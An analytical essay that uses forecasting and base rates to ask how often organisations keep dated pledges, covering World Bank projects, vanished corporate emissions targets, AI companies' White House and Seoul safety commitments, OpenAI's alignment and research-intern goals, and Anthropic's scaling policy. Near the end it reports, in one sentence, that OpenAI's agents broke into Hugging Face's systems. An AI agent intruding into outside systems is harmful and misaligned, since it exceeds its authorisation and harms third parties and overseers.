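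The staff could have predicted outcomes as well as the models did and still given less accurate ratings, because a project manager may know that a project is in trouble and report that it is on track. Either way, someone who has only the staff's ratings would do better to use the record of similar projects. *Good Countries or Good Projects?* (Bulman, Kolkma and Kraay, 2015) compared how project performance at the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank relates to features of the country and of the project itself. Such comparisons concern how well a project turns out, not how far its staff will overrate it.

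*Optimism Bias and World Bank Project Performance* (Ika and Feeny, 2022) examined more than 2,800 projects that the World Bank appraised between 1960 and 2019. It compared the economic return that the Bank estimated at approval with its estimate at closure, and found that about 60% of the projects were prone to optimism bias. If errors had been equally likely in both directions, the figure would have been about 50%, so the Bank's estimates leaned towards optimism, but not overwhelmingly. The return at closure is also an estimate, because a road or a dam produces benefits for decades. If staff were still too hopeful at closure, the comparison understates the original optimism.

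The World Bank's incentives help to explain why its staff would give generous ratings. *Behind the Mirror* (2016), the Independent Evaluation Group's evaluation of the Bank's self-assessment, found that staff approached the task with a "compliance mindset" and were less candid as a result. It attributed this to an excessive focus on ratings, more attention to the volume of work than to results, and a belief that people learned little from the reports. It also found that only the evaluators regularly used the information to learn. A later paper by the Independent Evaluation Group adds that managers tend to reward new lending and fast spending. A project manager who reports a problem therefore risks a poor rating and may get little help.

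The evaluators recommended changing the system to better suit projects that experiment or change course. Systems for rating research milestones should also allow for this. If a team is rated poorly whenever an experiment gives a negative result, it has a reason to promise only what it already knows how to do, or to describe a failure as partial success.

### What an independent judge can miss

Independent evaluators can correct a generous reading of the evidence, but their ratings still depend on what projects measured. In 2008 the World Bank's evaluators complained that projects collected too little evidence of what they had achieved, which made it hard to judge their effects.

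The rules for rating can also be lenient. The Independent Evaluation Group rates World Bank projects on how far they achieved the objectives stated at design or "formally modified" later. A project that replaces a difficult objective with an easier one can therefore get a good rating even from an impartial evaluator, just as a NASA project can meet a new baseline after badly missing the first. Changing an objective may still be the right response to new circumstances.

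Timing also affects the independent ratings. Among World Bank projects closed up to the 2023 fiscal year, the share that evaluators rated moderately satisfactory or better rose from 68% to 83% and then levelled off at 84%. The Independent Evaluation Group cautions that it had not yet evaluated all the recent projects, and that projects evaluated quickly tend to score higher. For example, if it had evaluated 60 of 100 projects and found 53 satisfactory, the share would be 88%. If it then found 30 of the remaining 40 satisfactory, the share would fall to 83% without any rating changing.

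Advice from an independent judge also helps only if someone acts on it. The evaluators make recommendations, and managers respond with action plans. Since 2012 the Bank has tracked progress on these plans with ratings from "complete" to "negligible". According to Devex's *World Bank failing to follow watchdog advice, says IEG report*, the evaluators accused managers of failing to act on most of their advice. Because managers write the plans themselves, they can also earn a "complete" rating for a modest plan that leaves most of the original problem unsolved.

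## Public pledges on emissions and on AI safety

Companies with emissions pledges sometimes stop reporting on a target, which leaves a gap in the record like Open Philanthropy's unscored forecasts. For emissions, however, researchers could work out some of the missing results from other figures the companies published.

Companies rarely attach a probability to a public pledge on emissions or AI safety, so readers can't tell from their records whether they were overconfident. The records can still show how often companies keep such pledges, which gives readers a base rate for the next one.

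### Emissions targets that disappeared

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined 1,041 firms with emissions targets that ended in 2020. The firms had reported these targets to CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental data from companies. The study included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered most of the emissions from a firm's own operations or from the energy it bought. On average, the firms promised a cut of about 24%.

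By their own reports, 633 firms met their targets and 88 missed them. The other 320 stopped reporting on a target they had not yet met. For example, a firm might announce a 2020 target in 2016, report its progress for two years, and then never mention the target to CDP again. All 320 kept answering the survey, since the researchers excluded firms that stopped.

The success rate depends on how one counts the 320 vanished targets. Among the 721 firms with a known result, 88% succeeded, but the rate falls to 61% if the vanished targets count as unmet. The failure rate also depends on which firms are included. Jiang and colleagues report 9% because they divide the 88 failures by all the firms, while Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives about 12% because it divides them by only the firms that disclosed a result. Neither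 figure counts the vanished targets as failures.

The true success rate probably lies between 61% and 88%. Some of the vanished targets were absolute, meaning that the firm had promised to cut its total emissions rather than its emissions per unit of output. These firms still disclosed their emissions, from which Jiang and colleagues calculated that 63.2% would have missed. If the same share of all 320 firms with vanished targets missed, about 118 met their targets without reporting it, and the overall success rate was 72%.

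The last column of the table shows the Brier score of a reader who had given every firm a 90% chance of success.

| Treatment of the 320 vanished targets | Successes | Success rate | Brier score of a 90% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 633 of 721 | 88% | 0.11 |
| 36.8% count as met | 751 of 1,041 | 72% | 0.23 |
| All count as unmet | 633 of 1,041 | 61% | 0.32 |

The reader looks almost perfectly calibrated if the vanished targets are excluded, but did worse than someone who forecast 50% every time if those targets are all counted as unmet.

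The middle row is only an estimate, because targets set per unit of output may have fared differently. But a miss rate of 63% is about five times the rate among firms that reported a result, so a missing result is evidence that a target will be missed. Without other information, a company that has stopped reporting on a target is more likely than not to miss it.

Jiang and colleagues think that some of the firms that stopped reporting on a target dropped it once they expected to miss it, while others replaced it with a more ambitious one that ended later. The evidence fits a mixture of the two. The firms that stopped reporting cut their emissions about as much as firms that met their targets, but they were more likely to have fallen behind schedule in earlier years. The pandemic explains little, since only 15% of them stopped reporting in 2020.

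Vanished targets can also distort comparisons between groups. In the energy sector, 15 firms succeeded, two failed and 11 stopped reporting. In the materials sector, which includes mining and chemicals, the figures were 62, 17 and 42. Leaving out the vanished targets gives success rates of 88% for energy firms and 78% for materials firms. Counting them as unmet makes the rates almost equal, at 54% and 51%.

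Even the 61% may be too high, because the firms judged their own progress and a firm that met one target but stopped reporting on another counts as a success. However, the researchers confirmed that firms reporting failure had cut their emissions less than those reporting success. They also found that firms with more ambitious targets were no more likely to fail, so overly ambitious targets don't seem to explain the misses.

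### Why a company might stay silent

Firms had little reason to admit missing a target. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 firms that missed their emissions targets, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged the miss. The twelve firms that issued press releases about their results had all met their targets. The news media covered three of the 88 failures, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan, and all three companies had already disclosed the failure.

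Announcing a target had improved firms' media coverage and environmental ratings, but the researchers found no significant effect of missing it on share prices, media sentiment, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals.

Investors may have penalised the few firms whose failures made the news. Shares in Kraft Heinz and FedEx did 5.8% and 4.2% worse than expected in the days around the articles, and both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that investors penalise firms for admitting they missed a target and don't penalise those that say nothing.

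Targets vanished more often in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure or carbon pricing. This may be because firms there feel more pressure to succeed and would rather drop a target than miss it, or because firms elsewhere report successes less accurately. Targets vanished less often in countries with a freer press and among firms whose emissions attracted more media attention.

AI developers' safety pledges resemble corporate emissions targets in that companies choose them, announce them to public approval, and usually report on their own progress. But an emissions target has a number and an end date, so an outsider with the right data can determine whether the company met it. Many of the promises AI companies have made to governments don't include a number or an end date.

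### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need in order to copy it.

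Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company earned a point if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described. For example, to earn the point for "empowering" its trust and safety team, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

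Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 of them, or 76%, and the whole group discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording in the commitments.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13%). Apple had signed less than six months before the cut-off date. Different versions of the paper put the average at 52%, 53% or 54%. The sixteen scores add up to 252 of 480 points, an average of 52.5%.

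Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. One passage in Wang and colleagues' paper gives the average as 22.9%, but this contradicts their other results. None of the other five companies earned all three of the commitment's indicators, so each scored at most 66.7% and the average across all sixteen can't exceed 21%.

### Why a disclosure score is not a success rate

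AI companies' average score of 52.5% may understate how many of their promises to the White House they kept. A company scores zero on an indicator if it broke the promise, or if it kept the promise but published nothing about it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. If companies had published evidence for only 70% of the promises they kept, an average score of 52.5% would mean that they had kept 75% of their promises.

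Companies have the most reason to keep quiet about how they protect model weights, because a detailed account of their defences could help a thief. The 17% score is therefore weak evidence that the weights were badly protected. Wang and colleagues reply that companies could disclose more without much risk, since at least one company had published enough to earn each of the three points. Some of the companies that scored zero largely don't develop models, so they had few weights to protect.

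The scoring also overstates companies' performance in other ways. The highest average, 92%, was for marking audio and images as AI-generated, but many companies earned those points because they made no models that generate audio or images. Without that commitment, the overall average would fall from 52.5% to about 46%. Every company also earned a point for joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, whether or not the company shared anything there.

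The researchers also gave companies credit for constructive steps even when their other behaviour seemed to contradict those steps. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Another judge could reasonably have refused the point, because nobody had defined what protecting children would require.

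The independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman gave a more lenient assessment in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first companies signed. He said that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly.

Stein-Perlman's main example was bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting faults. OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models, while Google's, Microsoft's and Meta's excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. He thought the commitment was so loosely worded that even a programme with such gaps arguably complied. Wang and colleagues read it more strictly, and the average score on that commitment was 34%.

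Some companies, including Meta, have defended their records. Stein-Perlman found no sign that Meta tested whether its models could copy themselves, an ability explicitly mentioned in the commitments. A Meta spokesperson told Transformer that the company had no specific test for this but assessed whether its models could carry out cyber attacks on their own, which might be a step towards self-copying. Meta has also argued that it fulfilled the promise to share information by publishing details of its models' abilities and limits. Wang and colleagues gave it credit for public reporting but not for information sharing, which they took to mean sharing more than is already public.

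Salesforce also cited its bug bounty programme, but had not said whether the programme covered its AI systems. Anthropic went further than most by publishing a page that lists each of its commitments beside the actions it has taken. Outsiders can use the page to see what to check, though it doesn't prove that the actions were sufficient.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, had an average score of 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The average for all sixteen may therefore be too pessimistic a guide to whether a member such as OpenAI or Anthropic will keep a new pledge. But the forum publishes technical reports about safety practices, so its members may also be better at documenting what they do, and the scores don't distinguish better documentation from doing more.

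### The Seoul deadline

The promises AI companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 are much easier to check, because they set a deadline for publishing a document. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies committed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on February 10, 2025. This commitment fits the definition of a safety milestone.

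Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released detailed policies before the summit, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The other thirteen companies had almost nine months to write theirs.

About ten of the sixteen companies had published a framework by the deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list compiled while xAI's policy was still a draft, includes frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. It doesn't show when each one appeared, so one or two could have come slightly late. However, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, gives the same total, classing six companies as fully compliant, four as partly compliant and six as having fallen short.

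METR named four signatories without a framework: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR did not count either as a framework for severe risks.

| What counts as success | Signatories | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any safety document, including IBM's and Samsung's | 12 of 16 | 75% |
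| A framework for severe risks, including xAI's draft | 10 of 16 | 63% |
| The same, without xAI's draft | 9 of 16 | 56% |
| Every component that the companies had promised | 6 of 16 | 38% |

Including the three companies that had already published their policies makes the record of meeting deadlines look better. Of the other thirteen, seven (54%) published a framework, or six (46%) if xAI's draft doesn't count.

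The figures in the strictest row rest on one organisation's judgement. ITU took them from a tracker run by The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog that campaigns for AI companies to keep their safety promises. Under the Seoul text, a company's document had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, explain how the company chose them, and describe how it would keep risks below them. The company also had to commit not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep risks below those thresholds.

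The Midas Project found that ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every component. It also graded the quality of the companies' policies, giving six companies an F and Anthropic the highest grade, a B-. A company could therefore fulfil every component on paper and still get a mediocre grade. Some policies also made commitments conditional. Meta promised some of its security measures only as far as they were "commercially practicable", and Google said its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

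### What happened after the deadline

xAI set itself a second deadline. Having published only a draft in February, it was due to release a revised policy by May 10, 2025, and missed that date. By December METR no longer marked the policy as a draft, so a lenient count would record this goal as met and a strict count as missed. Like the four NASA projects that slipped again after getting a new baseline, xAI missed a date that it had set when much of the work was already done.

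None of the six companies that missed the Seoul deadline outright had published a policy by the end of 2025. In December, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies. Ten were among the sixteen that signed in Seoul, and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, were among the four that signed later, which made the total twelve of twenty signatories.

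This record is better evidence of whether companies tried to keep the pledge than of how well they forecast. Publishing a document is largely within a company's control, unlike solving a research problem. The six companies may have given the work a low priority, or decided that the pledge didn't apply to them, since the text covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The pattern doesn't look like the planning fallacy, because Buehler's students and NASA's engineers often ran late but most of them finished eventually. A company that was merely too optimistic about a policy document should have published it a few months late.

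*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve developers and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to judge whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice found in any of the twelve would score 54%, three times the median, so the median was about 18%. These scores measure the quality of the frameworks, not how often companies followed them.

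### The record in 2026

The most recent broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), which uses evidence up to June 3. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators covering subjects from testing to whistleblower protection. Seven of the nine companies had signed the Seoul commitments.

| Company | Signed in Seoul | Full safety framework by June 2026 | Answered the survey | Overall grade |
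|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Yes | No | Yes | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | No | D- |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | No | F |

Mistral and Z.ai still had no full framework sixteen months after the Seoul deadline. xAI had one, but its overall grade fell from a D to an F, below Z.ai's. The reviewers complained that xAI's framework did not link a breach of its thresholds to any decision about releasing the model. Meeting the Seoul deadline therefore poorly predicted how the reviewers would later judge a company's safety practices.

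The grades are not success rates either, because the experts applied their own standards of good practice, whatever the companies had promised. Each expert also decided how much weight to give each indicator. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence in October 2025, which none had pledged to do. The institute campaigns as well as assessing companies, and its chair, Max Tegmark, describes AI companies as "sprinting toward a cliff" in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

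The index also describes companies changing their pledges before they had to keep them. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as having weakened or abandoned promises to stop unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026. Some of the companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. The reviewers called this moving the goalposts.

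A promise to pause has no date, so it is not a safety milestone, but withdrawing one creates the same problem as dropping an emissions target. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach as the science develops if they explain the change publicly. A company that does this is more open than one that silently deletes a target, but people who relied on the original promise can no longer do so.

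According to the index, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. Their condition is that well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. The argument for this condition is that a company that stops alone may fall behind less careful rivals. But the companies have not defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide that the condition had been met, so nobody can yet judge whether they have kept the promise.

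## OpenAI's dated research goals

OpenAI has publicly set deadlines for two large research goals. In July 2023 it gave itself four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, but ten months later it dissolved the team leading that work. In October 2025 it said it aimed to have an AI "research intern" by September 2026, and on September 6, 2026 it said it had met that goal.

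Only the first goal is a safety milestone. The second is about what OpenAI's systems can do, so it doesn't belong in a base rate for safety work. Comparing the two is still useful because the same company chose and worded both.

### A four-year deadline for alignment

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced a new team whose goal was to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. Superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, didn't exist then, but OpenAI thought it could arrive within the decade.

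Developers at the time aligned chatbots largely by having people rate their answers. This stops working once people can't judge the answers, for instance because the AI has hidden a flaw in a long computer program. OpenAI planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a human expert, check that people could trust it, and then run it on a vast scale to solve the problem of aligning AIs whose answers people can't judge.

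OpenAI called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and said "we're not guaranteed to succeed", though it was optimistic that a concerted effort could solve the problem. It gave no probability of success. In a footnote, it added that a solution would have to include evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community.

Under that footnote, researchers outside OpenAI would decide whether the problem had been solved, whereas Anthropic grades its own safety goals. But researchers have no procedure for declaring a problem solved, and OpenAI didn't say how many of them it would have to convince.

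### What the team's leader forecast

Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, led the team with Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist. Leike told Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, that nobody knew how soon a solution would be needed, so the team chose an ambitious deadline that it thought it could still meet. In McConnell's terms, the deadline is a target because it depends partly on when the company would need the result.

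In *24*, an episode of his podcast on AI risk, Filan (2023) told Leike that a play-money market gave the project a 15% chance of success. Leike replied that whether it would succeed within four years could be a much harder question than whether the plan would work. He gave an 85% chance that some version of the plan would align superintelligence, up from about 60% a year earlier, but he set no deadline, so this was not a forecast of meeting the four-year goal. Sutskever does not appear to have given a figure.

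The 85% and the 15% are compatible. Together they imply that if the plan works at all, it has about an 18% chance of working within four years (0.15 / 0.85). But if OpenAI misses the four-year deadline, a forecast of 85% gets a Brier score of 0.72 and a forecast of 15% gets 0.02. Quoting Leike's 85% as his confidence in the four-year goal therefore makes him look far more overconfident than his words justify.

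Leike also gave Filan interim goals for the team. By mid-2025, it would want a set of techniques it could trust, with mostly engineering left to do. By mid-2026, it would want to have nearly finished the automated alignment researcher. Outsiders could have used these checkpoints to judge progress well before 2027. However, Leike allowed for delay if AI models weren't yet good enough to do the research, since the problem would then also be less urgent.

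Some outsiders doubted the plan itself. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, welcomed the resources OpenAI had promised but could not see how the plan made the hard parts of the problem easier.

### The team's work and the missing compute

The team had about 20 people when Leike spoke to Wiblin, and he expected to hire at least ten more by the end of the year. One of its projects tested whether a weak supervisor could train a stronger AI, as people would have to do with a superintelligence. In December 2023, the team reported that GPT-4, after training on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, could perform nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

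The stronger model therefore performed better than its supervisor but still fell short of its own full ability. This was progress on one part of the plan, in a setting where researchers could check the answers. In May 2024, more than a year before the first of Leike's checkpoints, Sutskever and Leike both left OpenAI, and the company dissolved the team.

OpenAI had also promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the four years. Compute is processing power, mostly from specialised chips. Leike told Wiblin that the 20% was a share of all the compute OpenAI then had access to or had on order. Fortune (2024) reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI never gave the team this compute.

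This doesn't quite prove that OpenAI broke its promise. Leike had said the compute was for the problem, not necessarily for his team, because another group might use much of it to apply the team's methods on a larger scale. The promise also covered four years, and only ten months had passed. At an even pace, OpenAI would have supplied about a fifth of the compute by then. But the announcement included no total or schedule, so outsiders could not tell whether the company was on track.

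OpenAI could keep the promise in full and still give alignment a shrinking share of its resources. If the company's total compute grew tenfold, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 2% of the new total. Leike thought it was better to compare the promise with earlier spending on alignment, and said it was much more than a threefold increase over that.

OpenAI's four-year deadline is July 2027, so it hasn't missed the goal yet. But it is unlikely to succeed, because it has dissolved the team and both of the team's leaders have left.

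### What outsiders expected

On the day OpenAI announced the goal, a user called NMorrison opened the question *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* on the forecasting site Metaculus. The forecast probability was 1% in September 2025, with 215 forecasters, and 1% again in June 2026, with 218.

The question is whether OpenAI will announce a solution by June 30, 2027, so a false claim of success would count as a yes and an unannounced solution as a no. The forecast still limits how likely a real solution can be. If OpenAI would announce a real solution nine times out of ten, the forecasters' 1% chance of any announcement implies at most about a 1.1% chance of a real solution.

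Both readings date from more than a year after OpenAI dissolved the team, so they don't show whether forecasters doubted the goal from the start or only began to when the team was dissolved. The 15% that Filan mentioned in July 2023 is better evidence of early opinion, and suggests that forecasters in that market were already doubtful.

Users of Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, asked different questions about the same effort. The answers depended on who judged success and on how each question would be settled if the team closed.

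| Question | Who decides | Result or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Will OpenAI announce success by June 30, 2027? | OpenAI, by making the announcement | 1% (June 2026) |
| Will the team succeed by July 5, 2027? | Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his pessimism about alignment | No (May 2024) |
| Will the team make a significant breakthrough before 2027? | The question's author | No (May 2024) |
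| Will OpenAI say after 2027 that it doesn't know how to align a superintelligence? | OpenAI's leaders, by what they say | 23% |

*Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?* resolved to no in May 2024, because its rules counted the end of the team as a failure unless Yudkowsky believed it had already succeeded. *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research* was also resolved to no by its author that month, two and a half years early. Anyone scoring forecasts of the goal therefore has two results from May 2024 and must wait until 2027 for a third, although all three questions concern the same project.

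The last row comes from *Will OpenAI publicly state that they DON'T know how to safely align*, a small market that runs until 2031. Its 23% and the 1% on Metaculus together imply that OpenAI will most likely announce neither success nor failure, though the figures come from different groups of forecasters and may not fit together exactly. Jiang and colleagues found similar silence among companies that missed emissions targets. Leike, who no longer works at OpenAI, had told Filan that the company would have to tell the public if it missed the goal.

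OpenAI may prove more candid than traders in that market expect. It wrote in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it did not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while keeping those systems aligned. The company didn't mention its 2023 goal, but this statement is hard to reconcile with having nearly solved the problem.

### The automated research intern

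That post was mainly about the second goal. In *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*, Bellan (2025) reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had announced that goal in a livestream on October 28, 2025. Altman said the company was on track for an "intern-level research assistant" by September 2026, which suggests confidence but doesn't quantify it.

The word "intern" was also ambiguous. In March 2026, S5 Labs' *OpenAI's Path to Autonomous AI Researchers* described the goal as a system that could independently work through specific research problems from start to finish. In *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern*, AI Productivity expected the intern to run experiments on its own and make small scientific discoveries.

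When OpenAI declared success, it defined the intern as an AI that does "well-defined research tasks" while people direct it, some of them long enough to keep an experienced researcher busy for a few days. This definition is easier to satisfy than the earlier descriptions because it requires neither independence nor a discovery. But those descriptions came from outsiders, so they don't prove that OpenAI lowered its own standard. The definition also sets no minimum success rate, so a system that finished one such task in ten could arguably meet it.

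OpenAI said it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". Most of the figures it published show how much its researchers use AI agents, which are systems that can carry out a series of steps on their own:

- By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers.
- Agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour.
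- The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, although the company also had much more compute.

Heavy use suggests researchers find the agents helpful, but it doesn't show that the agents can do an intern's job. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 workdays measure how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Four agents that each spend two hours on a failed experiment add a full workday to the total. KultureGeek's *OpenAI affirme disposer d'un stagiaire de recherche automatisé* similarly criticises the count of experiments, because badly designed ones can produce more useless leads.

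The best evidence for the claim is how often agents completed the tasks that researchers gave them. OpenAI used an AI system to judge the results and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention. If agents succeeded at 70% of the tasks in that group, they would have completed fewer than 35% without help.

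A task of a few days is several times longer than that. OpenAI says agents need more steering as tasks become more complex, so multi-day tasks probably required help more often. Needing help is consistent with the company's definition, which allows for human direction, but it would be a problem under a definition that required the intern to work independently.

The success rates also exclude tasks with an uncertain outcome, so they may be too high. Open Philanthropy's unscored forecasts created the same uncertainty, but the number of those forecasts was public.

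Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) criticises OpenAI for setting the goal, defining it, taking the measurements and grading the result itself. OpenAI did publish evidence against a generous reading of its claim, and it called its measurements preliminary, but outsiders cannot check the grade without access to the tasks. A fair count would record the goal as met on time under OpenAI's own definition and as unverified under any stricter one.

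### Why the second goal was easier to meet

Leike gave one reason in 2023, before OpenAI set the second goal. He told Wiblin that researchers already knew how to make models smarter, but nobody knew how to align a superintelligence. OpenAI could expect to get closer to a research intern by continuing to improve its models, but alignment needed a breakthrough, and research managers have a poor record of predicting breakthroughs.

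The intern also had a shorter deadline, a little over ten months instead of four years. That left less time for a reorganisation or a change of leadership to end the project, and the company could already roughly predict what its next models would do.

OpenAI could also declare success more easily with the intern, because it could use its own tests. To meet the alignment goal, it would have to convince outside researchers. Leike said it would not be enough for OpenAI to convince itself, because people so easily persuade themselves that they have done good work. A company that judges its own capability goals but lets outsiders judge its safety goals will publish a lower success rate for safety, even if it does equally well at both.

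The intern also had more people working on it than Superalignment, which relied on a small team and two leaders, although OpenAI expected other teams to contribute. AI Productivity, citing MIT Technology Review, says the company refocused its entire research operation on the automated researcher. The intern was the first stage of that project, and everyone in the research organisation who used coding agents was helping to test it.

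The company also had stronger commercial reasons to build the intern, because an agent that can write code and run experiments is useful to paying customers as well as to OpenAI's own staff. Altman announced the goal on the day OpenAI completed a restructuring that made it easier to raise capital. The announcement may have helped to attract investors, although the timing alone doesn't prove that this was its purpose. Leike expected some, but not all, alignment research to be commercially valuable too.

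Commercial value matters because projects inside a company compete for compute. In August 2026 OpenAI imposed security restrictions on work with Astra, its newest model. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, the number of chips assigned to Astra fell by 59.2% within a week, and other models took up about 85% of the freed chips. If other projects absorb spare chips that quickly, a promise to give safety research a fifth of the company's compute is unlikely to hold unless someone reserves specific machines for it.

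All these differences favoured the intern goal, so the comparison can't show which mattered most. Perhaps alignment was too hard, and the team would have failed even with all the compute it wanted. A safety goal that the whole research staff worked on, or a capability goal with an outside judge, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

Two goals are also very weak evidence of how often OpenAI meets its targets. If OpenAI misses the alignment goal, it will have met one of the two. The probability of that result is 50% if its true success rate is 50%, and 32% if the true rate is 20% or 80%. These are two of its most prominent goals, and it may have met or missed many smaller ones without announcing them.

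### The automated researcher due in March 2028

OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and the company says it is making "strong progress". This is another capability goal with an unclear definition. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, took it to mean an AI that could carry out entire research projects on its own. In September 2026 OpenAI described a system that would work "under human supervision" to advance AI and alignment research.

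Supervision could mean approving a project once a year or correcting an agent every hour. OpenAI could make the goal testable by publishing a set of research projects now, along with the success rate it expects and the amount of human help it will allow. An outside group could then run the test in 2028.

OpenAI might also miss the date on purpose. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that when the company announced its intern, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was calling for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown by AI developers. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks that summer after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A longer pause could delay the automated researcher for good reasons, so a useful forecast would give separate probabilities with and without one.

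The new goal resembles a step in the old alignment plan. Leike wanted an automated alignment researcher nearly finished by mid-2026, about 20 months before the date OpenAI now gives for its automated researcher. But he told Wiblin that his team's job was to make sure people could trust an AI's alignment work, not to make the AI good at research, which he expected to happen anyway. OpenAI could meet its 2028 goal with a system that does excellent research and still not know whether to trust its alignment work.

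## Anthropic's safety roadmap and its stated confidence

By October 19, 2026, Anthropic had reported results for seven of the dated goals on its safety roadmap. It said it had met six and retired one. An outsider who counted only the goals met by their original dates would count between three and five.

### From a pledge to pause to a list of goals

Anthropic published its first scaling policy in September 2023. It listed levels of dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company would need for each before going further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called this a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate protection. GovAI describes it as a commitment to pause.

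Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. It also said that governments had acted slowly and that one company might be unable to build the safeguards for more capable models, since the research institute RAND had judged that stopping the most capable attackers from stealing model weights was "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined those safeguards so that complying was easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

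Anthropic now separates what it recommends for the whole industry from what it expects to do whatever its rivals do. Its roadmap sets dates for some of its own plans, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" targets. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) adds that the company will "strive to avoid" weakening a goal simply because it could not achieve it. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 8, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still states that the roadmap's goals are not hard commitments.

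### Can a goal bind a company that may revise it?

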